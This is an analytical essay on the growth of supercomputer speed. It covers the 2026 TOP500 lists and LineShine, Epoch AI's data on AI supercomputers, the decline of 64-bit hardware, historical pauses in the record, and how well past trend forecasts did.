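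El Capitan still has the higher peak speed, at 2.82 exaflops to LineShine's 2.74. LineShine took the lead because it reached 80 percent of its peak on Linpack, while El Capitan reached 64 percent. Lockwood points out that a machine without accelerators loses no time copying data to and from them. If TOP500 ranked machines by peak speed, the record would not have risen in June 2026.

LineShine is also no more efficient than Frontier was four years earlier, at 52.1 gigaflops per watt against Frontier's 52.2 in June 2022. It uses twice as much power, 42.2 megawatts. The record therefore doubled entirely because of higher power use, whereas nearly all of the growth from 2013 to 2022 came from better efficiency. El Capitan is somewhat more efficient, at 60.9 gigaflops per watt.

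American export controls partly explain this. LineShine's designers could not buy American chips, and Lockwood infers that most of the machine's processors, memory and network equipment are Chinese. The builders have not disclosed the processors' manufacturer or manufacturing process. They saved on optical links, which left the top of the network with about an eighth of the capacity the nodes could use. That is enough for Linpack, which needs relatively little communication.

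LineShine was running by the end of 2025, but it nearly stayed off the TOP500 list, as several earlier Chinese machines had. Lockwood heard that its designers had to fight officials for permission to submit the result. He also quotes a New York Times report that Dongarra, one of the list's editors, was told in China that the government had not funded the machine, so its designers felt free to submit it. Without LineShine, El Capitan would still hold the record, and the growth factor from June 2022 to November 2026 would be 1.12 a year instead of 1.17.

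### The 2026 lists

The ten fastest machines on the November 2026 list have the same ranks and speeds as in June. Only 27 of the 500 machines are new, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The June list had 44 new machines (Tarre 2026, *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift*), and the previous November's had 45. The fastest newcomer, at South Korea's KISTI supercomputing centre, ranks 12th with 343 petaflops.

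Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the total measured speed of the list as 19.57 exaflops, up 4.4 percent from 18.74 in June. The speed of the 50th machine rose more, by 12 percent, as did the speed needed to qualify, which rose by 7.3 percent to 2.86 petaflops.

The measured total for the list was 14.99 exaflops in November 2025, according to TOP500, and it grew by 31 percent over the following year. LineShine supplied almost half of that growth. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) gives a higher total of 22.16 exaflops for November 2025 because it adds up peak speeds. Comparing that figure with the next year's measured total would wrongly suggest that the list shrank by 12 percent.

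Low turnover on one list is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. In November 2020, when the list's total performance was 2.43 exaflops, TOP500 (2020) also reported the fewest new machines since 1993 and a "flattening" growth curve. Over the next six years the total grew eightfold, or by a factor of 1.42 a year. That is almost exactly the rate from 2014 to 2022, so the list as a whole has not slowed further.

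This steady growth depends on a few very large machines. The ten fastest now supply half of the total. The speed of the slowest machine on the list rose from 1.32 to 2.86 petaflops in the same six years, a factor of only 1.14 a year, compared with 1.91 a year before 2008.

### The growth of AI supercomputers

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps a public dataset of the computers that companies and governments use to train AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of these machines from 2019 to 2025. To be included, a machine had to use chips suited to AI, stand on a single campus and have at least 1 percent of the speed of the largest AI machine of its time.

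Epoch AI fitted a line to the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7. The number of chips and the speed per chip contributed equally, each growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. According to Epoch AI, training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took two weeks but would have taken less than two hours on Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer of early 2025.

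Colossus belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and is in Memphis, Tennessee. By March 2025 it had 200,000 Nvidia chips, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power, seven times as much as LineShine. Its peak speed was 2.0 × 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

The growth factor is lower when calculated from one record holder to the next. In January 2019 the fastest AI supercomputer was Summit, which also led the TOP500. Colossus, 6.2 years later, was more than 50 times as fast, which is a factor of about 1.9 a year. The fitted line is steeper because Summit was far ahead of most other machines in 2019, so performance in the rest of the top ten had further to rise. Over the same period, the TOP500 record rose from Summit's 143.5 petaflops to El Capitan's 1.742 exaflops, a factor of 1.5 a year. The AI record therefore grew faster than the TOP500 record, but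 the difference is smaller than when the fitted factor of 2.5 is used.

Pilz and colleagues compare their result with the leading TOP500 machine, whose performance they say grew by a factor of 1.45 a year from 1994 to 2023. That figure understates the longer trend, since the record grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year over the same period. Growth in AI supercomputers looks less unusual compared with the TOP500's first two decades, when the record grew by a factor of 1.9 a year.

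Higher spending accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in the speed of AI machines, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and their power needs by 2.0, while speed per watt grew by 1.34. The speed of companies' machines grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for those of governments and universities. The companies' share of the total speed in the dataset rose from about 40 percent to 80 percent.

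The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and it covers governments better than companies. Adding a missing company machine could therefore change the estimated growth rate, and the shift towards private owners is probably larger than it appears in the data.

Growth has continued since. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks have the combined computing power of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, an average of about 165,000 per site. The average site is therefore not far below the size of Colossus in March 2025.

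The two largest sites are Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX, which now includes xAI, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Together they have 2.12 million H100-equivalents, so the larger has at least 1.06 million. That is 5.3 times as many as Colossus had 20 months earlier, so the largest site has grown by a factor of at least 2.7 a year.

Epoch AI also estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI chips exceed 15 million H100-equivalents. The 96 sites alone have more than that, so the worldwide estimate is probably older than the figures for the sites. Five large American companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

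### Why one scale does not fit both

Multiplying the short numbers used in AI takes much less circuitry than multiplying Linpack's 64-bit numbers. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, and a common 16-bit format has 11. The circuitry needed grows roughly as the square of the number of digits, so a 64-bit multiplication takes about (53/11)² = 23 times as much as a 16-bit one. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need less energy to move.

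The ratio between the two speeds varies from chip to chip, because chipmakers decide how much of each chip to use for each format. The table gives peak speeds for three generations of Nvidia chips, taken from *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* by Dongarra, Reed and Gannon. The speeds are for tensor cores, the parts of the chip that multiply whole blocks of numbers.

| Nvidia generation | 64-bit speed (teraflops) | 16-bit speed (teraflops) | Ratio |
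|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2022 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |
| Vera Rubin, 2026 | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

Between Nvidia's Hopper chips of 2022 and its Rubin chips of 2026, 16-bit speed per chip quadrupled while 64-bit speed halved. A data centre that replaced its Hopper chips with the same number of Rubin chips would therefore move up in Epoch AI's ranking and down in the TOP500's.

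Epoch AI's dataset also lists peak speeds instead of measured ones. For Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, these choices can change the reported speed by a factor of about 180. Its measured speed is 0.22 exaflops, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives peak speeds of 0.32 exaflops at 64 bits, 20 at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits.

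TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, formerly called HPL-AI, a lower-precision version of Linpack that is closer to AI work. El Capitan leads with 16.7 exaflops, 9.6 times its Linpack speed when it ran the test. LineShine is fourth with 7.9 exaflops, only 3.6 times its Linpack speed, because its processors have no separate low-precision accelerators and do not support 8-bit arithmetic. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine in Japan with Blackwell chips, is 24.4 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on Linpack. It has 6 percent of LineShine's speed on Linpack but 42 percent on HPL-MxP. Experts whom Reuters interviewed for a report in The Express Tribune (2026) also said that LineShine's first place on the TOP500 does not make it the fastest computer for AI.

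### What Colossus might score on Linpack

A rough conversion is possible for a machine whose chips are known. Pilz and colleagues think that Colossus had about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in March 2025. Both belong to the Hopper generation and have the same arithmetic speed, so its 64-bit peak was

200,000 chips × 67 teraflops = 13.4 exaflops.

Microsoft's Eagle, which also has H100s and ranks seventh on the November 2026 list, reached 561 of its 847 petaflops on Linpack, or 66 percent. At the same share of its 64-bit peak, Colossus would score 8.9 exaflops, four times as much as LineShine and 45 percent as much as all 500 listed machines combined. Dividing Colossus's 16-bit peak by LineShine's Linpack speed would make Colossus look 91 times as fast.

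The estimate of 8.9 exaflops is probably too high. It assumes that all 200,000 chips could work on one problem and that a machine 16 times Eagle's size would lose no efficiency. But even if Colossus achieved only half the percentage of its peak performance that Eagle did, it would be twice as fast as LineShine.

If xAI had submitted such a score in 2025, the record would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year between June 2022 and November 2026, even if no later machine had beaten it. With half that score, the factor would have been about 1.4. So the official record has grown very slowly partly because of who submits scores.

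In 2025 Epoch AI's dataset listed a planned version of Colossus 2 with 550,000 newer chips and 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second at 16 bits, seven times the rate of Colossus. The same conversion suggests much less growth at 64 bits. Epoch AI assumed that 330,000 of the chips would be Nvidia GB200s and 220,000 would be GB300s. If each GB200 matches the 40 teraflops of the Blackwell chip in the table, the GB200s have a 64-bit peak of 13.2 exaflops. The GB300s would raise this to 22 exaflops if they were equally fast and would add nothing if they had no 64-bit hardware. The planned machine would therefore be between 1.0 and 1.6 times as fast as Colossus at 64 bits.

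### Why scientific machines have grown so little

The TOP500's editors attribute the low turnover of November 2026 to the AI boom. According to ITPro, they think memory and other components have become hard to get because AI companies buy so many, and that technology itself has not slowed. They think growth has moved to "AI factories", the large data centres where companies train and run AI models. They also describe a move from capability systems, built for single enormous calculations, to capacity systems, which handle many smaller jobs.

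Shortages can explain why few new machines appeared in 2026, but not the whole slowdown since 2022. According to The Next Platform, the Energy Department settled El Capitan's rough design and budget in 2019, before the boom in AI spending. The machine ended up with 1.9 times the planned performance and cost about 20 percent more than planned. LineShine relied mostly on Chinese suppliers.

The loss of double-precision hardware also explains only part of the slowdown. Neither El Capitan nor LineShine uses Nvidia chips, and an LX2 processor is almost as fast at 64 bits as a Hopper chip. But Nvidia's chips supplied about half the total speed of the accelerated machines on the November 2025 list, so the change affects many lower-ranked computers. A laboratory that replaces its Hopper chips with the same number of Rubin chips will get half the peak 64-bit speed.

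Programmers can recover some of the lost speed by rewriting a program to use 64-bit numbers only where accuracy requires them, or by imitating 64-bit arithmetic with several low-precision operations. The Next Platform describes one technique of the second kind, the Ozaki method, which uses 8-bit integers. Dongarra and colleagues list Rubin at only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, down from 4,500 trillion for Blackwell, so on Rubin the method would have to use another number format. It is also unclear how many scientific programs use mixed precision in practice.

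Governments tend to buy supercomputers in waves. The three American exaflop machines, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, all entered the list between 2022 and 2024, and their laboratories do not replace them every year. The Next Platform calculates that the machines new to the November 2025 list had a combined peak of 1.48 exaflops, about half that of the new machines in June 2025 and a third that of those in November 2024. Oak Ridge received Summit in 2018 and Frontier in 2022, but it does not expect Frontier's successor, Discovery, until 2028.

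Discovery is unlikely to return the record to the 1.47 line. According to The Next Platform, its makers promise three to five times Frontier's performance. If that applies to Linpack and to Frontier's current speed of 1.353 exaflops, Discovery will reach 4.1 to 6.8 exaflops, while the line reaches 11.1 exaflops in June 2028. The record would then have grown by a factor of 1.24 to 1.35 a year from Frontier's debut to Discovery. This is faster than the growth since 2022 but slower than the growth before it, which suggests a further slowdown rather than a pause. Another large machine, possibly an unannounced Chinese one, could change this.

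Argonne's planned Solstice might raise the record sooner, but only slightly. It is due to have 100,000 Blackwell chips, which at 40 teraflops each would give it a 64-bit peak of 4 exaflops. If it reached the same share of its peak as Eagle, it would score about 2.7 exaflops, 1.2 times LineShine's speed. Its 16-bit peak would be slightly higher than Colossus's was in March 2025.

Prices are rising too. The Next Platform compared flagship machines since the 1970s by price per teraflop of 64-bit peak speed. Only Aurora was cheaper than El Capitan, and Intel wrote off $300 million of Aurora's $500 million contract because of the delays. The Next Platform expects later machines to offer considerably less 64-bit speed for the same money, because AI companies have driven up the price of accelerators and the networks that connect them.

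The prices of the next American machines are very uncertain. The Next Platform guesses $6 billion for Solstice and $4 billion for Discovery, which together exceed the Energy Department's entire science office budget of $8.24 billion for 2025. But it also mentions a report that Discovery might cost only $500 million. It suspects that the department will rent part of each machine rather than buy the whole. Lux already works in a similar way, with half of its time going to the department's programme for using AI in science and half to AMD, which makes its chips.

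Private owners who do not submit results also keep the reported record and total lower than they would otherwise be, though this does not slow anyone's work. A company gains little by stopping a machine worth billions of dollars to run a test its customers do not care about.

### Has the technology slowed?

The TOP500's editors say that technology has not slowed, which is true at low precision but not at 64 bits. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per watt at 16 bits grew by a factor of 1.34 a year until 2025, and chips such as Rubin continue to get faster at low precision. At 64 bits, the most efficient exaflop machine on the November 2026 list, JUPITER in Germany, reaches 63 gigaflops per watt, only 21 percent more than Frontier did in June 2022. Efficiency would have risen fivefold if it had kept growing by a factor of 1.44 a year, as it had over the previous nine years. Chipmakers can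 still improve their products, but they now mostly improve arithmetic that Linpack does not measure.

Dongarra and colleagues argue that scientific computing has become a niche that depends on hardware designed for much larger markets. Scientists once influenced chip designs because they bought the first and largest machines, but AI companies now buy far more. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own AI chips, and outsiders often cannot access the newest ones.

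They advise scientists to adapt their methods to this hardware. Weather forecasting is their main example of what AI can do. Models trained on 40 years of weather data can produce a ten-day forecast in seconds instead of hours, with accuracy that rivals the best conventional forecasts. But these models fail in conditions unlike their training data, and detailed physical simulations remain better at predicting rare events such as tornadoes. They therefore advise researchers to combine the two, for example by using an AI model to search many possibilities and a simulation to check the most promising.

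They also call for a national programme to produce the same scientific results with about a hundredth of the energy. With efficiency improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, better hardware alone would take 16 years to achieve that. The programme would therefore also have to find better algorithms and new designs that move less data. The authors want it to build large prototypes and accept that some will fail.

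LineShine is the clearest exception to their account, since its designers built a processor for 64-bit simulation instead of adapting one made for AI. Lockwood estimates that the machine cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He doubts that its processor will be used in any other computer, because features such as the built-in network connection are so specialized. If he is right, the cost of designing the processor can't be spread over other machines. The same problem made custom vector processors too expensive for most buyers in the 1990s.

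## What the pauses have in common and where they differ

The table compares eight of the machines that held the record while it stood still or barely rose. Growth returned to about its old rate after the first five, but it has been slower since Tianhe-2 took the lead in 2013.

The jump is the speed at which the record stopped rising, divided by the previous record holder's best speed. The expected wait is how long growth at the trend rate would take to match that jump. The actual wait runs from the machine's first appearance to the end of the flat stretch. The assumed trend is growth by a factor of 1.58 a year for the CDC 7600, 1.47 for Frontier and 1.9 for the others.

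| Record holder | Record flat | Jump | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Main cause | What ended it | Old growth rate afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 7600 | 1969–1976 (7 years) | 12 | 5.4 | 7 | Failed successors | Cray-1 | Nearly |
| Numerical Wind Tunnel | Nov 1994–June 1996 (1.6 years) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | Few makers and buyers of very large machines | Two Hitachi machines | Yes |
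| ASCI Red | Nov 1997–June 1999 (1.6 years) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | One buyer's timetable | Faster chips in the same machine | Yes |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002–Nov 2004 (2.4 years) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | Early jump | Blue Gene/L | Yes |
| Blue Gene/L | Nov 2005–Nov 2007 (2 years) | 7.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | No close rival, so no hurry to enlarge it | 40 more racks | Yes |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013–June 2016 (3 years) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Slower growth across the list | Sunway TaihuLight | No |
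| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016–June 2018 (2 years) | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Continued slow growth, late American machines | Summit | No |
| Frontier | 2023–Nov 2024 (under 2 years) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Few large purchases, AI machines not listed | El Capitan | No, slower still so far |

Tianhe-2's record stood two years longer than expected, the CDC 7600's 1.6 years longer and the Numerical Wind Tunnel's 1.3 years longer. None of the other records stood more than half a year longer than expected. The three long delays had unrelated causes, and growth recovered after two of them. An overdue new record therefore suggests that something has gone wrong, but not that the problem will last.

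Waiting times also don't always reveal a slowdown. El Capitan overtook Frontier slightly ahead of schedule, but it raised the record by a factor of only about 1.45, and Summit had raised it by only 1.31. If new machines arrive on time but are only a little faster than the old ones, the record still falls behind the trend.

The choice of baseline changes some of these results. The CDC 6600 had held the record for five years when the 7600 replaced it. If the 6600 was on the trend when it appeared, rather than when it lost the lead, the expected wait for the 7600's successor falls from 5.4 years to about five months.

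Measuring each system against the line that starts in June 1993 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year gives a more consistent comparison. On the last list before the record rose again, the Numerical Wind Tunnel, ASCI Red, the Earth Simulator and Blue Gene/L were each 8 to 12 months behind the line, while Tianhe-2 was 22 months behind. But Tianhe-2 was only 10 months behind in November 2014, and it first fell outside the earlier range in June 2015, at 16 months. For most of its time in the lead, the record alone gave no reason to think that this pause was different.

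### Why the record stood still

Before 2022, chips kept improving during every flat stretch, and the machine that ended the stretch was usually in development before the stretch was half over. Physicists began planning CP-PACS in 1991, and the Energy Department ordered Blue Gene/L five months after the Earth Simulator took the lead.

The Earth Simulator is the clearest case of an early jump, but there were others. Strohmaier and colleagues list the record for every November from 1993 to 2014, and it did not rise in 5 of those 21 years. Three of the five flat years came right after a year in which the record rose 3.6-fold or more. In the years after the first four flat years, growth averaged a factor of 1.90, close to the average of 1.82 for the whole period.

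In the 1970s the record stood still because the planned successors to the CDC 7600 failed or fell short. Such failures can set performance back permanently, since even the machines of the 1980s did not catch up with the earlier trend. The risk is greatest when few organisations are building very large machines. By 2004 enough organisations were building them that two unrelated computers passed the Earth Simulator on the same list.

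Purchase cycles largely explain the pauses of 1997 to 1999 and 2005 to 2007. Faster machines were technically possible, but the date of the next record depended on when American weapons laboratories bought, upgraded or enlarged a machine. Such pauses are short, and a delivery a few months earlier or later can create or remove one.

After 2013, performance growth slowed across the rest of the list as well as in the record. TaihuLight ended the record's flat stretch, but growth remained slow because each generation of the largest machines no longer used much more electricity than the last.

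Since 2022 the record has also stopped covering the largest computers, because AI companies rarely submit results. Progress in 64-bit arithmetic has slowed as well, so these missing computers explain only part of the slowdown.

Several of these causes can act at once. The Earth Simulator would have made a much smaller jump if ASCI Q had arrived on time and at full size, and American export controls probably lengthened Tianhe-2's lead. Eight cases are also too few to test five explanations of those same cases, so the explanations are more useful as a list of things to check the next time the record stops rising.

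### What an observer could have known

Three kinds of public information might have helped an observer tell a pause from a slowdown: growth in the rest of the list, the number of processors per machine, and large machines on order. June 2004 and June 2015 are good dates for testing this, because on both dates the record had been unchanged for exactly two years.

The growth factors in this table come from comparing the figures TOP500 published in 2004 and 2015 with those from a year earlier in each case.

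| Growth over the previous year | June 2004 | June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 machines | 2.17 | 1.32 |
| 100th machine | 2.71 | 1.83 |
| Slowest machine | 2.55 | 1.23 |

All three measures were growing faster than the usual factor of 1.9 a year in 2004 and more slowly than that in 2015. But someone who followed only the 100th-ranked machine in 2015 could have concluded that growth was almost back to normal.

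Turnover on the list supports the same conclusion. During the Earth Simulator's lead, TOP500 reported that 182 machines dropped off the list in November 2002 and 215 the following June, a rate it called well above average. During Tianhe-2's lead, only 116 dropped off in June 2014 and 81 in June 2015. Low turnover is not always a sign of slowing growth, however. It was also low in November 2020, when the list's growth did not slow any further.

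The list's editors noticed the slowdown early. In June 2014, just when Tianhe-2's successor was due, TOP500 reported that the slowest machine on the list appeared to be on a different growth path from the one before 2008. The editors were less sure about the largest machines, because average speed had fallen behind its trend on only two lists. In November 2015, TOP500 reported that growth in the average had dropped to about 55 percent a year, the same rate as for the slowest machine. It also described a recovery from the very low growth of the previous three years, so even then the evidence was mixed.

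Counting processors would have revealed the slowdown in ordinary machines, because the number of chips in a typical new machine grew much more slowly after 2008. After two years at the lower rate, the number was below the old trend by a factor of 1.45, and after four years by a factor of 2.1. Someone who repeated the count every year could probably have noticed the change by 2012. Counting cores was less useful. TOP500 reported that the average rose from 38,700 cores per machine in June 2013 to 50,495 in June 2015, but part of this increase came from chips with more cores.

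Among the record holders, the number of processors is a poor guide to speed. The Earth Simulator and TaihuLight both had fewer processors than the machines they overtook. Blue Gene/L, by TOP500's count, had more than six times as many processors as the Earth Simulator but was only twice as fast.

Machines on order were the best guide to when the record would rise. The contract for Blue Gene/L, public from November 2002, called for a machine faster than the Earth Simulator by 2005. Two prototypes entered the top ten in June 2004 (*IBM is the world's leading provider of supercomputing systems*, 2004). Network Computing's *Top 500 Supercomputers List Shows IBM A Big Winner* reported that IBM expected the finished machine to be the fastest in the world the next year. The article gave its speed as 64 teraflops, apparently a mix-up with the planned number of racks, but even that speed would have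 been 1.8 times the record.

In late 2015, the machines on order suggested that the record would soon rise but that growth would stay slow. The Next Platform (2015) described a slide from a Chinese conference expressing regret that a 100-petaflop machine had missed that year's list. A Linpack result of 100 petaflops in June 2016 would still have been only 65 percent of the 1.9 line's value. Aurora, which the United States had ordered for 2018, had a planned peak of 180 petaflops, about a third of the line's value for June 2018. insideHPC (2015) forecast an exaflop machine in the first half of the 2020s, probably towards the end of that period, and no longer in 2018. Arrival in 2023 would have meant growth by a factor of 1.40 a year from Tianhe-2.

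Orders can mislead too, because buyers cancel or reduce them and some machines are secret. ASCI Q never reached its planned size, and Intel never built the first version of Aurora.

### The arithmetic of delay

The effect of a pause on a forecast depends on what happens afterwards. If growth resumes at the old rate with no catch-up, every later threshold is delayed by the length of the pause. For example, if speed normally grows by a factor of 1.9 a year, a tenfold rise interrupted by a two-year pause takes 5.6 years instead of 3.6.

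If the record stands still for two years and a new machine then returns it to a trend of 1.9-fold annual growth, the record jumps by a factor of 1.9² = 3.6. A twofold rise, due after 1.1 years, arrives 0.9 years late, but a tenfold rise arrives on time. If the new machine closes only part of the gap, the record is still ln S / ln g years behind, where S is the trend speed divided by the actual speed and g is the trend's annual growth factor. When TaihuLight took the lead, the speed on the 1.9-fold trend was 1.66 times its own, so the record was still ln 1.66 / ln 1.9, or 0.8 years, behind.

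The Earth Simulator took the record past 30 teraflops eight months ahead of the 1.9 line. The record then passed 50 teraflops a year late, 100 teraflops five months late and 200 teraflops two months early. The error in a forecast for those years therefore depended heavily on which threshold it was about.

With a lasting slowdown, the delay keeps growing. Speed takes ln R / ln g years to rise R-fold, so if the growth factor falls from g1 to g2, the delay is

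delay = ln R × (1/ln g2 − 1/ln g1).

The table compares a two-year pause with two lasting slowdowns. The growth factor of 1.55 is for the slowest machine on the list after 2008, and 1.38 is for the record from June 2013 to June 2026.

| Rise in speed | Years at 1.9 | Years at 1.9 after a two-year pause | Years at 1.55 | Years at 1.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 100-fold | 7.2 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 14.3 |
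| 1,000-fold | 10.8 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 21.4 |

A slowdown to 1.55-fold growth a year delays a tenfold rise in performance by slightly less than a two-year pause does. It delays a thousandfold rise by five years, two and a half times as long as the pause does. The two delays are equal for a rise of about 16-fold. Whether growth has paused for two years or slowed to 1.55-fold a year therefore matters little for forecasts a few years ahead, but a great deal for forecasts a decade or more ahead.

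Slowdowns are also harder to notice than standstills. If speed grows by a factor of 1.55 a year, it takes 6.3 years to fall as far below the old trend as it would in two years without growth.

### Statistical models of technology trends

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well past trends predict the costs of technologies. They started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each technology, they chose points in the past, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before each point and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with the actual costs.

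Their model is a random walk with drift. If y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the previous one ended, so the effects of a shock are permanent. After a flat year, the model predicts normal growth from the current level, which delays every later threshold by a year. The more common method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat departures from it as temporary, which predicts full catch-up. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

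They also worked out how the error grows. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m past changes, the variance of the error after τ years is

K² × (τ + τ²/m),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from new shocks adding up. The second comes from misjudging the drift, which adds the same error every year and so matters most in long forecasts.

The same formula can be applied to the November supercomputer speeds from 1993 to 2013. These give 20 yearly changes, with an average growth factor of 1.87 and a K of 0.49 in natural logarithms. One standard deviation of error is then a factor of 1.6 after one year, 2.1 after two, 3.4 after five and 6.6 after ten.

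On this model, the record should have risen 3.5-fold between November 2013 and November 2015, but it did not rise at all. If the trend had not changed, the probability of this was about one in twenty. A similar calculation gives about one in seven for the Earth Simulator's flat year, from November 2002 to November 2003. So two flat years were only weak evidence that the trend had changed, even though they came at the start of a real slowdown.

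The model does not fit the record perfectly, because the record cannot fall and its large rises tend to come before small ones. From 1993 to 2014 the correlation between one year's growth and the next was −0.37, although 21 changes are too few to be sure the pattern is real. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite in their cost data, where good years tended to follow good years. If the negative correlation is real, a flat year after a large jump is even weaker evidence of a slowdown than the model implies.

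Some of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data changed course, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless. Their forecasts also improved with longer histories, up to 16 years in their main test, which is a reason not to discard old data after a short flat stretch. In November 2015, the supercomputer record's average annual growth factor was 1.77 over the previous 22 years but only 1.68 over the previous five. The five-year figure was closer to what followed. But the five-year average had also been 1.68 in November 2007, and the record then grew by a factor of 2.06 a year for the next five years.

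*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. It fitted trend lines rather than a random walk, and found that the square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 0.025 a year. The best rule was Wright's law, which links cost to the total number of units ever produced, but assuming a steady yearly fall in cost worked almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction. So production figures might not have given forecasters much more warning of a slowdown.

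The long-term fall in the cost of solar power also paused in the 2000s, when the cost rose for a few years, partly because materials became more expensive. Industry experts expected the fall to resume. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond still found that the cost of solar modules had fallen by an average of about 10 percent a year since 1980.

Over longer periods, there is probably no single normal growth rate. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues analysed six series of record values for data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which began in the nineteenth century. They rejected steady exponential growth for all six because growth had accelerated. A smoothly accelerating curve fitted about as well as two straight lines with a break between them, so the data could not show whether the change had been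 gradual or sudden. They also warned that people can support almost any story by choosing where each segment starts and ends.

The measured growth rate of the supercomputer record also depends on the starting date. From November 2015, just before TaihuLight appeared, to Frontier's debut in June 2022, the record grew by a factor of 1.71 a year. If the period starts one list later, with TaihuLight, the factor is 1.51, and from Tianhe-2's debut in 2013 it is 1.47. All three are below 1.9, so growth slowed from each of these starting points, though the apparent size of the slowdown varies.

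## How forecasts based on the trend turned out

Forecasts made around 2000 by extending the supercomputer trend were right to within about a year for speeds up to a petaflop, which the fastest supercomputer reached in 2008. Forecasts of the first exaflop machine were two to three and a half years too early.

Some forecasters worked on supercomputers. Hans Meuer, Erich Strohmaier and Horst Simon edited the TOP500. Others wanted to know when computers would be fast enough for human-level AI: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

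The table treats a forecast that gives only a year as a forecast for the middle of that year, and it counts a speed as reached on the date of the first list that includes it. If a forecaster gave no growth factor, the table shows the one his dates imply.

| Forecaster | Speed | Growth factor per year | Date forecast | Date reached | Arrival compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meuer, 1997 | 1 teraflop for the slowest machine on the list | 1.84 | 2005 | June 2005 | On time |
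| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^14 | 1.59 to 2 | 2004 to 2008 | June 2005 | Within the range |
| Bostrom, 1997 | 10^17 | 1.59 to 2 | 2015 to 2024 | June 2018 | Within the range |
| Moravec, 1998 | More than 10^14 | At least 1.6 | By 2008 | June 2005 | In time |
| TOP500 editors, 1999, and Simon, 2002 | 100 teraflops | 1.8 | 2005 | June 2005 | On time |
| TOP500 editors, 1999, and Simon, 2002 | 1 petaflop | 1.8 to 2 | About 2009 | June 2008 | 1 year early |
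| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 1.8 | 2010 | June 2013 | 3 years late |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 1.5 to 1.7 | Early 2010s | Nov 2011 | On time |
| Meuer, early 2008 | 1 petaflop for the slowest machine on the list | 1.85 | June 2016 | June 2019 | 3 years late |
| Meuer, early 2008 | 1 exaflop | 2.0 | Nov 2018 | June 2022 | 3.6 years late |
| Legg, 2009 | 1 exaflop | 1.8 | 2020 | June 2022 | 2 years late |
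| Meuer and Gietl, 2012 | 1 exaflop | 1.88 | 2019 | June 2022 | 3 years late |

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil counted instructions, operations or calculations per second rather than FLOPS. The table treats these units as equal to FLOPS, as Bostrom did when he later checked his own forecast.

### Forecasts that spanned the Earth Simulator's lead

In 1997, after fitting exponential curves to four years of TOP500 lists, Meuer predicted that every machine on the 2005 list would exceed a teraflop. At the time, only ASCI Red did. According to HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008), he later wrote that many in his audience probably thought he was crazy. The slowest machine on the June 2005 list ran at 1.166 teraflops, according to TOP500.

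Strohmaier and colleagues used the same method in 1999, with six years of lists. Their fitted lines reached 100 teraflops in 2005. For the petaflop, they assumed that performance would double every year, although they had measured growth by a factor of only 1.8 a year for the top machine. Doubling every year from ASCI Red's speed in June 1999 gives a petaflop in spring 2008, when Roadrunner passed that speed.

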